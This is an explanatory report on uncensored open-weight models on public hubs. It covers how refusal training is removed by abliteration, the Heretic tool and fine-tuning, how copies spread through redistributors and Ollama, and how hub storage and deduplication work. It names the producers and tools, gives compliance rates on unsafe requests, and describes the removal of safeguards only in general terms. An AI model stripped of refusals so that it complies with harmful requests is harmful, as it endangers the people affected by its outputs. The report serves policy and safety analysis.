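# Uncensored AI models on public model hubs: copying, storage, hosting rules and the proposal to publish adapters instead

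## What an uncensored model is and where it is published

An uncensored model is a freely downloadable AI model that somebody has modified to refuse few or no requests. The original models come from companies such as Alibaba, Meta, Google and Mistral, which release some of their models to the public. The person who modifies a model usually uploads it to a model hub, a website that stores models and lets anyone download them. Other users then compress the modified model and upload the results, so it can soon be in dozens of places under slightly different names.

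### Weights, checkpoints and refusals

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. A fairly short program uses them to determine the next piece of text from the text so far. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over an enormous number of examples, until the output is close to what the developer wants. After that, the weights change only if someone trains or edits them again. The set of files that holds the weights is called a checkpoint. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the checkpoint of a model with 27 billion weights is about 54 gigabytes.

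Some developers keep their checkpoints private. Users of ChatGPT or Claude, for example, send requests to the company's servers and can't download the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the checkpoint, so anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and change it. Some companies, including OpenAI, publish some models and keep others private.

Models learn to refuse requests in a late stage of training. In the first and much longer stage, the developer trains the model on a vast body of text, after which it will continue text on almost any subject. The developer then trains it on example conversations, including requests it should refuse, and on pairs of answers in which a reviewer has marked the better one. This further training adjusts the model's weights so that refusal becomes the most likely response to certain kinds of request. NPR reported in *These AI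 models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that chatbots refuse innocuous ones.

The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, not in a separate list of forbidden topics that a developer could lock away. The training that produces it leaves most of the model's underlying knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can therefore remove most of the refusals cheaply, and the developer cannot recall or patch a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

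A company that runs a model on its own servers can also put a filter in front of it, watch for abuse, close a customer's account or replace the model with a corrected one. None of these defences works on a checkpoint that someone has downloaded to their own computer. NPR also pointed out that a downloaded model works without an internet connection, so its developer cannot see what people ask it.

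Uploaders apply the label "uncensored" themselves, and a model that carries it may not comply with every unsafe request. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), written at the AI security company 10a Labs, is the most detailed recent account of the field. It cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The company Venice.ai, by contrast, reported a refusal rate of only 2.2% for an uncensored model it had commissioned. The two figures come from different tests, so they show only roughly how much these models vary.

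### From Alibaba's release to a laptop

Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights developed by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, went through the whole sequence in the spring of 2026. Alibaba Cloud published the weights on the hubs Hugging Face and ModelScope, and announced access through its own servers for customers who did not want to run the model themselves.

The model drew attention because it was small for what it could do. It takes up 55.6 gigabytes, compared with 807 gigabytes for an older Qwen model that it reportedly beat on coding tests. The programmer Simon Willison made the size comparison in a post of 22 April, which the news aggregator uptospeed (2026) carried.

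An uncensored version was out by the next day. *Huihui-Qwen3.6-27B-abliterated* (2026), a listing on the website of Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for paying customers, gives the publication date as 23 April. The account that published the model, huihui-ai, is a producer, meaning an account that publishes models it has itself made uncensored. Alibaba's original is the base model, the published model from which somebody made the new version. (AI researchers often use the term only for a model that has had no refusal training, but on hubs it has the wider meaning.) "Abliterated" refers to abliteration, a common way of making a model uncensored by editing its weights directly. Uploaders also use the word as a label so that others can find such models in a search.

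The listing shows the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter a work and pass it on, and other accounts soon did. One of them uploaded the model again under a shorter name, *Qwen3.6-27B-abliterated*. Its Hugging Face page still has the producer's own text, which describes the work as "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation" and warns about sensitive or controversial outputs. A redistributor is an account that converts or compresses someone else's model and uploads the result, generally without needing to contact the producer. Garcia and colleagues saw no sign of coordination between producers and redistributors, and found that some redistributors convert models because users ask them to.

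Redistributors mostly quantise models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Willison ran a quantised copy of Alibaba's original that took up 16.8 gigabytes instead of 55.6, or roughly five bits per weight instead of sixteen. At that size, the model fits in the memory of a well-equipped laptop, while the full checkpoint needs a workstation or a rented server. Quantisation reduces precision, but the loss is usually tolerable at this level. The uncensored version has the same number of weights as the original, so it shrinks by the same amount.

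A third account made a quantised copy of the uncensored version in AWQ, a format meant for graphics cards. Its page, *Huihui-Qwen3.6-27B-abliterated-AWQ*, lists both the huihui-ai model it was made from and the Alibaba model that one was based on, so readers can trace the copy back to the original. However, Garcia and colleagues could not establish the origin of the base model for 6.3% of the repositories they collected, mainly because redistributors had renamed copies and left out this information.

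Ollama is a free program that downloads a model and runs it on the user's own computer with a single command. huihui-ai offers its Qwen3.6 models there as well as on Hugging Face. In June 2026 the counter on Ollama's page for these models, which apparently counts downloads, stood at 100,100. That figure covers both the 27-billion-weight model and a 35-billion-weight one, and the number of downloads may differ from the number of users. Still, it suggests that one producer's version of one model family can reach tens of thousands of people within a couple of months.

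At each of these steps somebody uploaded or downloaded a whole model, although most of what the model can do was Alibaba's work and the producer had changed only its willingness to answer. A producer can instead publish such a change as an adapter, a small file of changes that a program loads together with the unchanged base model. If huihui-ai had published one, users would have downloaded the 55.6 gigabytes from Alibaba's page and only the small file from huihui-ai. Some producers already train an adapter when making an uncensored model, but they can then merge it, which permanently adds its changes to the base weights, and upload a full checkpoint.

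Companies, as well as hobbyists, can start such chains. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, paid the creator of a well-known uncensored series called Dolphin to produce a version of Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Community redistributors repackaged it as they do amateur work, and Garcia and colleagues counted 73 copies of it on Hugging Face.

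### The hubs

Hugging Face, the most important hub for this topic, describes its contents as "Git-based repositories, which are version-controlled folders". Each uploader has a folder for each model, and the site keeps a history of every change to it. A repository normally includes a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model, its origin and its limits. Anyone can download the files by default, but uploaders can gate a model by requiring users to log in, accept terms or get approval first.

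Counts of "models" on Hugging Face are counts of repositories, and they overstate how many different models exist because two repositories can hold exactly the same weights. Garcia and colleagues found about 12,000 repositories connected with the removal of safeguards by March 2026, well under 1% of the hub. They warn that their figures have the same limitation.

Ollama has its own registry, which holds mostly quantised models that are ready to run. It is smaller than Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues found that more public software projects using uncensored models mention Ollama in their introductory notes (43%) than mention downloading directly from Hugging Face (14%). Because the registry stores its own copies, a model that Hugging Face removes can remain available on Ollama.

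GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, is a site for source code. It hosts the tools producers use to remove refusals from models, as well as the chatbots, security programs and other applications that people build on the uncensored models.

ModelScope is Alibaba's model hub and the nearest Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face. Chinese developers often publish on both, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.6-27B. Garcia and colleagues did not search ModelScope, so their totals are better read as a worldwide minimum.

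Civitai serves a different group of users, who share models that generate images. Many of their uploads are adapters that add a style or a fictional character to a popular base model. Publishing only the changes has been common there for years, so image models provide useful evidence of what happens when people share uncensored material this way.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the most important of these hubs, for $12,930,300,000. Nvidia said the hub had more than 18 million users and hosted 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and more than 3 million models. According to *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* (Estrada, 2026), the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and the companies expect to close the deal in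 the first half of 2027. Until then Hugging Face remains a separate company.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks promises about the hub's future, lists four. Three are in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform will stay open, model makers and users can keep uploading and downloading what they choose, and the hub will continue to support other companies' chips. The fourth, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to use Hugging Face, came from Huang and is not in the filing. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Huang had resigned with immediate effect.

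The second promise, to let people upload and download what they choose, bears on uncensored models. Taken literally, it would leave little room for removing anything. Nvidia probably did not mean this. Hugging Face already has content guidelines, and Huang's announcement was mostly about competition over whose models, chips and cloud services the hub would support. He did not mention uncensored models. Still, a new owner that has promised openness in a regulatory filing has a reason to be cautious about any rule that looks like a restriction on what developers may share.

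Regulators have so far concentrated on competition too. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters story of 28 October that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The hubs' role in distribution is also why so much of the argument over uncensored models is about them. Alibaba cannot retrieve Qwen3.6-27B from the people who have it, and nobody can monitor their laptops. A hub, however, can see what its users upload, and it decides what to store, how to label it and who may download it.

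When a user uploads a model whose main appeal is that it no longer refuses requests, a hub could leave it alone, label it, restrict access to it or take it down. Whichever it chooses, the hub has to account for copies on other accounts and other sites. Under a separate proposal, producers would publish only their changes, as an adapter, and leave the base model where its developer published it. This would save space, but it is much less clear whether it would make uncensored models less dangerous or easier for a hub to control.

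## How uncensored models are copied and repackaged

Most of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies that someone other than the producer uploaded. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia and colleagues counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026, about 2.4 copies per original. If a hub deletes an original, the copies stay up on other accounts.

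### Counting originals and copies

Hugging Face has no official list of uncensored models, so researchers have to search for them. Garcia and colleagues used 43 search terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that suggest one only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. They also reviewed everything 15 prolific producers had published, and searched the hub's datasets because some people upload training data for removing refusals. They found 17,727 candidates.

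They then used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the candidates. A repository counted as an original if its uploader had deliberately changed the model's safety behaviour, and as a compressed copy if it mainly repackaged an existing uncensored model in a format that is easier to run. GPT-5 also identified 547 merges, which blend an uncensored model with other models, and 178 datasets. It rejected the remaining 30% of candidates as irrelevant, which left 12,360 repositories.

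No human checked a sample of the classifier's decisions, and Garcia and colleagues did not measure its error rate. The classifier is probably least reliable at telling originals from copies, since people who rename a copy may not name its source. If 300 of the models classified as originals were compressed copies, the average would be 2.7 instead of 2.4.

The number of copies per original also varies widely around the average. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of the 192 originals from huihui-ai, the producer of the uncensored Qwen3.6-27B, an average of more than nine per original. Without huihui-ai, the overall average falls to about 1.9, and many originals probably have no copies.

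A popular model has several copies partly because different hardware needs different formats. The most common format is GGUF, which packs a model into a self-contained file that can run on an ordinary processor, with or without a graphics card. Another, MLX, is made for Apple's chips. A single GGUF repository can hold several files, each quantised to a different size, so there are more compressed files than repositories.

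Compressed copies account for 66% of the repositories in the 10a Labs data, and two earlier studies also found that they make up most of the supply. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 74.5%, using a different method and a wider definition of "uncensored". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found GGUF files in at least 53.5% of repositories, before counting other compressed formats.

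### The accounts that make the copies

Garcia and colleagues identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. They describe the two groups as mostly separate, which is fair, although 24% of producers (around 250 accounts) also redistribute models.

Many different accounts produce uncensored models. Most producers (61%) published only one, but the 22 busiest accounts made 31% of the originals. One of those accounts, MuXodious, uncensored models from 72 base-model families in 79 days.

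Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905, followed by Triangle104 with 936 and RichardErkhov with 364. The operator of the RichardErkhov account claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so one team may have made 40% of the copies. Smaller contributors include mlx-community, a group of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers, and tensorblock, a three-person conversion service.

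These accounts can handle such numbers because they have automated most of the work. mradermacher takes requests in public, and users have opened about 3,000 discussions on its request page. In one, titled *Request model*, the user legolasyiu asked for a GGUF version of a 12-billion-weight model. The reply was "queued!", and legolasyiu then requested several more models in the same thread.

YOYO-AI opened another thread, *To request a quant*. When a team member tried to add the requested model to the queue, the command froze. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to the team's computers, had stopped responding, and the computers had run out of work.

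Neither user was asking for a model labelled uncensored. The team converts ordinary models in the same way. Some redistributors do specialise. Triangle104, for example, picked models whose names or descriptions contained words related to uncensoring. For RichardErkhov, uncensored models are incidental, making up 364 of more than 26,000 models.

Garcia and colleagues report that uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output, but their percentages may rest on incomplete totals. They give 6% for RichardErkhov, although 364 out of 26,000 is only about 1.4%.

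Downloads are concentrated in a few accounts too. Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts hosting uncensored models in September 2025. The top five had 60.6% of the downloads, and the top twenty had 85.8%. The account mradermacher alone had 21.5%, from 18.5% of the repositories.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that changes at a few redistributors would affect far more of the supply than the same changes at a few producers. This is true of the supply at any one moment, but other accounts can take over a redistributor's work. Sokhansanj mentions TheBloke, an account that published many of the most popular compressed models and later became much less active. Other accounts kept converting models, and the conversion software is free.

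### The rise in originals since late 2025

Until late 2025, making an uncensored model took some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates the job. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

The timing strongly suggests that Heretic caused the increase in originals in November 2025. Garcia and colleagues found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's originals. The other methods together produced about 106 in November, not far above the earlier monthly average.

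Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of originals in early 2026, which would leave about 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier 22-month average of 89. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all originals don't indicate the method and another 17% mention abliteration but not a specific tool. The earlier average also understates the level reached by autumn 2025, because output was already growing before Heretic existed.

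The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Heretic's users were also more likely to publish more than one model, even though they had only a few months to do so. They published 4.6 models each on average, and 48.7% stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples.

Redistributors seem to have roughly kept up with the release of originals. Uploads of all kinds peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Subtracting 338 originals leaves around two other uploads for each original, most of them presumably compressed copies.

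Producers mostly work on whichever base models are popular. Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of the Chinese models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, while Meta's Llama has the largest share among Western models. Garcia and colleagues think producers choose Qwen because it is widely used rather than because they prefer Chinese models. Model size also matters, and 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on ordinary laptops and graphics cards.

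A new base model soon has uncensored copies. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included a DeepSeek model that its developer had last updated 11 days earlier. An abliterated version in GGUF format was already on the list, with 27,100 downloads.

### Applications use what is easy to install

A growing supply of original models does not by itself lead to more use. To see which uncensored models people build on, Garcia and colleagues searched GitHub for software that uses them. From 44,705 candidates, they kept 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to such a model.

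About 700 applications (43%) mention Ollama, and about 230 (14%) mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Ollama saves developers a step, because if a model exists only as a full checkpoint on Hugging Face, each developer has to convert it or ask users to do so.

The Dolphin family is the clearest case. It powers 499 of the applications, or 30%, which Garcia and colleagues attribute mainly to its place in Ollama's registry and secondarily to its creator's large output. huihui-ai has far more compressed copies on Hugging Face than most producers, but its models power only 109 applications. However, those include some of the best-known ones, and together they have 4,264 stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like), more than a third of the total.

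The dates also fit this explanation. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama was maturing and several months before Heretic appeared, so the surge in originals can't have started the acceleration.

Garcia and colleagues did not look at applications that use ordinary models, which leaves a gap in their argument. Ollama is a popular way to run any open-weight model, so 43% might be close to the normal rate. The growth in applications might also partly reflect a general boom in AI software. The data show that developers who use uncensored models favour the easy route, but not how many would give up if that route were closed.

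### Why the published counts differ

There are several other counts of uncensored models besides those in the three studies, and the numbers look inconsistent. NPR gave a figure for abliterated models in May 2026. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave another for July, covering three labels that uploaders use.

| Source | Data up to | What it counts | Number |
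|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | Repositories connected with removing safeguards, including datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
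| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

The two most recent counts are the lowest, though later counts would be higher if the methods were the same. The differences therefore come mostly from what people searched for and what they counted as uncensored.

Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak", but also for "roleplay". Many people make role-play models to write fiction, and some of these models may refuse requests as often as the originals. Sokhansanj removed models of the wrong type, such as image generators, but did not check that each remaining repository held an uncensored model. Garcia and colleagues rejected 30% of their own search results. If the same share of Sokhansanj's results were irrelevant, the true figure would be nearer 6,000, but this estimate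 is rough at best because the two searches used different words.

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests. On average they complied with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Garcia and colleagues cite a figure of 74.1%, which comes from an earlier preprint of the study. The test shows that the labels usually indicate a real difference in behaviour. But Sokhansanj chose the 20 partly for signs of modification and favoured large, recent models, so the result can't be used to estimate how many of the 8,608 are mislabelled.

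Many uploaders say little about a model's safeguards but do name the model and training data they started from, so Lin and colleagues tried to use that information to identify uncensored models. They collected 17,104 models, most of them through 15 search terms, and mapped which ones descended from which models and datasets. They labelled some of the entries by hand as censored or uncensored, then trained a program to classify the rest from their descriptions and their relations on the map. For example, a model trained on data full of harmful answers is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't say so.

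The program correctly classified 98.9% of the models that the researchers had already labelled, compared with 74.2% for a simple keyword search. However, many of the labelled examples came from models already tagged "uncensored", which are probably easier to classify. The researchers also tested 84 models that the program had classed as uncensored and judged all of them to be uncensored. They had drawn only 48 of these at random, 12 for each of four ways of making such models, and the other 36 were base models of those 48.

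Their definition is also much wider than the 10a Labs study's. They count any model without proper safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral released without any moderation mechanism. The list includes the older GPT-J and GPT-Neo for a similar reason. Nobody removed safeguards from these models, so a rule against doing so would not cover them.

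The news reports used narrower searches. NPR counted only abliterated models, so it left out those made by fine-tuning. It reported that the number of abliterated models had risen tenfold in under two years, from about 600 in 2024. Part of that rise came from producers switching to abliteration from other methods. In July 2025, Lin and colleagues could identify 548 models made by abliteration and 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning. By May 2026, according to research that NPR cites, abliterated models outnumbered those made in other ways. The total number of uncensored models has therefore grown more slowly than the number of abliterated ones.

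Stokel-Walker's figure depends on tags, which uploaders can choose freely or leave out. Removals may also have lowered it. For instance, Hugging Face no longer carries Triangle104's account, which had 936 compressed copies when Garcia and colleagues collected their data.

None of the five sources gives a count of distinct sets of weights. Excluding compressed copies leaves 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs data and about 2,950 models in the data of Lin and colleagues, so the number of different uncensored models may be in the low thousands. That estimate could be too high, because one person can re-upload another's full checkpoint under a new name, as happened with Qwen3.6-27B. Two producers can also apply the same tool to the same base model and get nearly identical results.

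Identifying the compressed copies is partly guesswork. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on Hugging Face, found that the hub has no single marker for quantised models, so it searched names and tags for words such as "gguf" and "4bit". The surveys of uncensored models depend on similar clues.

The counts in the table also leave out copies on other hubs. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs for the uncensored models they had found on Hugging Face, and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 and Alibaba's ModelScope had 1,670. The model cards there listed Hugging Face as the source. The models were on ModelScope despite Chinese regulation of uncensored models, which Sokhansanj gives as one reason for leaving that hub out. No survey covers private repositories or files that people share directly.

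### What the download figures can show

Neither the number of repositories nor the number of downloads shows how many people use a model. This matters because thousands of copies that nobody uses would do little harm. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for certain files in each repository. Every GGUF file counts separately, so anyone who fetches a whole repository with ten versions of a model adds ten downloads. A company that downloads a model to a new rented server each morning may add one download a day. Downloads can also undercount users, since a thousand people can use a chatbot that needed only one download.

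Hugging Face sells publishers anonymised logs of individual requests for their own models, as an extra on its Enterprise Plus plan. Publishers can use these logs to estimate the number of separate downloaders, but outside researchers have only the public download totals.

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the uncensored repositories together, with figures missing for about a tenth of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model from Alibaba, alone had 38.4 million by then. Lin and colleagues' figures imply a total of around 179 million, but nearly half of it comes from ten models, led by three of Mistral's own releases. Only 7.9% of the models on their list had more than 10,000 downloads.

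Sokhansanj probably undercounts downloads of quantised copies by treating a repository as uncompressed whenever its labels did not show otherwise. Sokhansanj found that quantised copies made up 47.5% of the repositories with usable data but only 10.1% of the downloads, and concluded that most people prefer the full versions. That is hard to reconcile with the 21.5% of downloads that went to mradermacher, who specialises in compressed copies.

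More recent figures also suggest heavy demand for compressed copies. Hugging Face's list of trending models in late October 2026 included an uncensored GGUF version of Qwen3.8-27B with 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's original.

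## What the copies cost to store and how hubs shrink them

Compressed copies make up most of the supply, and each is cheap to store. At Hugging Face's prices, storing a 27-billion-weight model in three sizes costs about $1.13 a month. Storage becomes expensive for accounts that upload thousands of models and for the hub as a whole, so Hugging Face limits how much people can upload and looks for ways to store less data.

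### Size and price

To find a model's size, multiply the number of weights by the bits per weight and divide by eight, since a byte is eight bits:

size in bytes = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 27 at 8 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits, or 94.5 gigabytes for all three versions. Real files differ a little, partly because model names round the number of weights. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* page lists a price of $12 a month for each extra terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of public storage, so storing all three versions would cost a customer $1.13 a month. Hugging Face's own costs may be lower.

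If the 26,000 models on the RichardErkhov account averaged 30 gigabytes, they would take up 780 terabytes. Hugging Face charges $10 per terabyte a month in its largest standard package, so storing them would cost about $7,800 a month. That would be a lot for a volunteer but very little for a company with revenue of roughly $150 million a year.

All the uncensored models on the hub probably take up less than a petabyte, which is 1,000 terabytes. If they average 50 gigabytes each, which is only a guess, the 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs data would need 618 terabytes and cost about $6,200 a month to store. In *ZipLLM*, a research project on model storage, Wang, Lan and colleagues put the total for all models at more than 77 petabytes. The uncensored ones would be about 0.8% of that.

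Chaumond (2026), a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote in June that the hub's storage had doubled in five months and would pass an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) before the end of the year. That total covers everything on the hub, including datasets. Similar forecasts have been wrong before. In 2025, Wang and colleagues expected models alone to reach an exabyte by the end of that year, but their later slides moved the date to 2027.

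### Hugging Face's storage rules

How much an account can store depends on what its owner pays:

| Account | Public storage | Private storage |
|---|---|---|
| Free | "Best-effort", with no fixed amount | 100 GB |
| PRO (individual subscription) | Up to 10 TB | 1 TB, then $18 per TB a month |
| Team | 12 TB, plus 1 TB per member | 1 TB per member, then $18 per TB |
| Enterprise | 200 TB, plus 1 TB per member | 1 TB per member, then $18 per TB |

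Owners of paid accounts can also buy between 1 and 50 terabytes of extra public space. Hugging Face began selling these add-ons on 26 February 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It sometimes grants free space for open-source work that a paid plan can't cover, but applicants have to show that people use what they publish, for instance through downloads or citations. In its rules, Hugging Face gives "hundreds of automated quants" as an example of uploads that count against an account's total, which fairly describes what the large redistributors upload.

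Hugging Face used to be more generous with storage. In late 2024 it started showing users their storage limits more prominently. An employee explained that only the display had changed and that people who quantise models could get grants, but many users had taken the change for a new restriction. Under a post by nyuuzyou (2024), one large uploader complained that nobody knew what the rules were. Another, Yntec, took 448 models (7.5 terabytes) offline in protest and wrote that most of them had no other source.

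The large uploader also claimed to be almost 5,000 times over a limit of 1 terabyte. That would be nearly 5 petabytes, which would cost about $50,000 a month at the price of the later add-ons. The figure may be exaggerated, since two months later Hugging Face put the total size of all GGUF files on the hub at a little over 3.5 petabytes.

On 10 December 2024 Chaumond, who posts on the hub as julien-c (2024), announced that public storage was free and "(unless blatant abuse) unlimited". Yntec apologised and restored the models. Hugging Face later stopped promising unlimited storage. At some point its rules gave free accounts "usually up to 5TB for impactful work", and the current version no longer includes that figure.

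By the end of 2025 some redistributors had run out of space. QuantStack (2025), a volunteer group that quantises image and video models, announced on 26 December that it could no longer upload anything. Hugging Face had told the group to buy a Team or Enterprise plan. QuantStack's founder could not afford the Team plan, which cost $20 a month per member, with a minimum of five members.

A few weeks later, ArtusDev, in *[QUANTING UPDATE]*, paused work with about 50 terabytes of quantised models online and planned to delete old ones. Another user worried that this would make older models hard to find. ArtusDev agreed that deleting them was not ideal, especially in EXL3, because few people produce that format and most models have no alternative copy. One redistributor had received a grant but was still publishing fewer mid-sized versions to save space.

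None of these complaints was about uncensored models. Hugging Face seems to have tightened the limits mainly because of cost and abuse. The uploader who claimed to be 5,000 times over the limit had noticed many repositories that looked like models but held other data, and another user mentioned people storing videos.

### Storing identical files and chunks once

Limits are one way to save space. Deduplication, which means storing identical data once, is another, and it doesn't require uploaders to change anything.

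In the simplest form of deduplication, a program computes a hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly differs between any two files that are not identical. If the hub already has a file with the same hash, it stores a reference to that file instead of a second copy. Users see no difference, and deleting one repository does not affect the others.

In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, the first version of the ZipLLM work, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) looked for duplicates among 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face. They found 1.2 million duplicates, and a third of all repositories contained at least one. Removing them would save only 8.2% of the space because the duplicates tend to be small.

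Matching whole files saves space only when somebody re-uploads another person's checkpoint without changing a single byte. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) gives the example of a user who edits a line of descriptive text in a GGUF file. Under Git LFS, which the hub used then, the user had to upload several gigabytes again, and the hub stored both versions in full.

Hugging Face's *Xet* documentation describes the system that has replaced Git LFS on the hub. Xet divides files into chunks and stores each distinct chunk once. If Xet cut a file every 64 kilobytes, inserting a few bytes near the start would shift everything after them, and none of the later chunks would match.

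Xet therefore uses the file's content to decide where to cut. A program slides a small window along the file, computes a hash of the bytes inside it, and makes a cut wherever the hash meets a fixed condition. Hugging Face illustrates this with a file that contains the word "transformers" three times in a row. If the letters "mers" trigger a cut, the file splits into three identical chunks, and the hub stores only one. If a user then inserts "super" before the last word, only the last chunk changes, to "supertransformers", and the hub stores only the new chunk.

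According to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, chunks average about 64 kilobytes in practice. When someone uploads a file, Xet looks for matching chunks in the same upload, then in the user's record of earlier uploads, and finally across all users and repositories.

Checking every chunk against the whole hub would take too long. Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) estimated that the 45 petabytes the hub held at the time would come to 690 billion chunks. Xet looks up only the first chunk of each file and roughly one in a thousand of the rest. When one matches, the result also includes the chunks stored near it, which probably match too. Xet ignores some short matches because a file whose chunks are scattered across the store takes longer to download.

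Repositories of quantised models can shrink a lot under this system. One repository had 29 quantised versions of Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, and Xet reduced it from 191 to 97 gigabytes. It also cut the estimated upload time by about four hours, on a connection of 50 megabits a second. (Hugging Face gives the speed in megabytes, but its times fit only megabits.)

Most uploaders don't seem to get any of this saving. In the discussion that ArtusDev started, one user had seen no effect on the quota figures and suspected that Hugging Face was keeping the saving. Hugging Face (2026) says it bills Enterprise customers for the deduplicated size, but doesn't mention other accounts. A volunteer who uploads those 29 versions may use 191 gigabytes of quota while the hub stores 97.

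### Matching tensors instead of chunks

A model's weights are arranged in tensors, tables of numbers that each belong to one part of the model. A large language model has hundreds of tensors. The usual file formats begin with a list of the tensors and their positions, so a program can hash each one without searching for where to split the file.

Wang and colleagues compared matching chunks with matching tensors on 1,742 models totaling 20.16 terabytes. The models contained 222 million distinct chunks but only 452,000 distinct tensors, so a hub that matched tensors would need a far smaller index. Their program processed 1,350 megabytes a second when matching tensors, compared with 52 when matching chunks.

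Matching whole tensors saved 11.1% of the space, and matching chunks saved 12.1%. Chunks did slightly better mainly because some developers add words to a model's vocabulary, which changes one very large tensor. That tensor no longer matches as a whole, but most of its chunks still do. Matching whole tensors reduced the Gemma 2 repository to 93 gigabytes, so the 29 versions must have many tensors in common.

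Hugging Face's early research found savings of 30% to 85%, but only for some modified models and for successive checkpoints from a single training run. In those cases, large parts of a model stay exactly the same. The 12.1% figure is a better guide to what exact matching saves across different people's versions of popular models.

### Why a small edit defeats exact matching

Exact matching saves so little because a modified model can be very close to its base model and still have hardly any data that is identical. Most large models use BF16, a format that gives each weight 16 bits. One bit holds the sign and eight hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number. The other seven hold a fraction that makes it more precise. The table shows what happens when an edit raises a weight by about half a percent, the smallest step possible at that point:

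| | Value | Sign | Exponent | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0234375 | 0 | 01111001 | 1000000 |
| Modified model | 0.0235596 | 0 | 01111001 | 1000001 |
| Bits that differ | | 0 | 00000000 | 0000001 |

A 64-kilobyte chunk holds about 32,000 weights, and changing even the last bit of one weight gives the chunk a different hash, so the hub has to store the whole chunk again. A 54-gigabyte checkpoint has roughly 820,000 chunks. An edit that changed one weight in each chunk would affect only 0.003% of the weights, but no chunk would match the base model. If the hub compared whole tensors instead, changing one weight in each of a few hundred tensors would have the same effect.

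How much storage exact matching saves on an uncensored model depends on how the producer made it. If the edit leaves some tensors unchanged, the hub can still store those once. If it makes small changes throughout the model, exact matching saves almost nothing.

The last row of the table is nearly all zeros, and long runs of zeros compress very well. A hub could therefore do better by keeping the base model in full and storing only a compressed record of the bits that differ in each modified version.

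### ZipLLM

ZipLLM is a storage system that works this way. Wang and colleagues designed it after surveying the language models on Hugging Face, where they found that modified models took up 3,243 of 3,269 terabytes, or 99.2%. Compressing the original base models would therefore save little space.

ZipLLM first removes duplicate files and tensors. It then lines up the remaining weights of a modified model with those of its base model and applies XOR, an operation that gives 0 where two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. The last row of the table is the XOR of the two rows above it. An ordinary compression program then shrinks the XOR result. When a user requests the model, ZipLLM decompresses this result and XORs it with the base model, which restores the modified model exactly.

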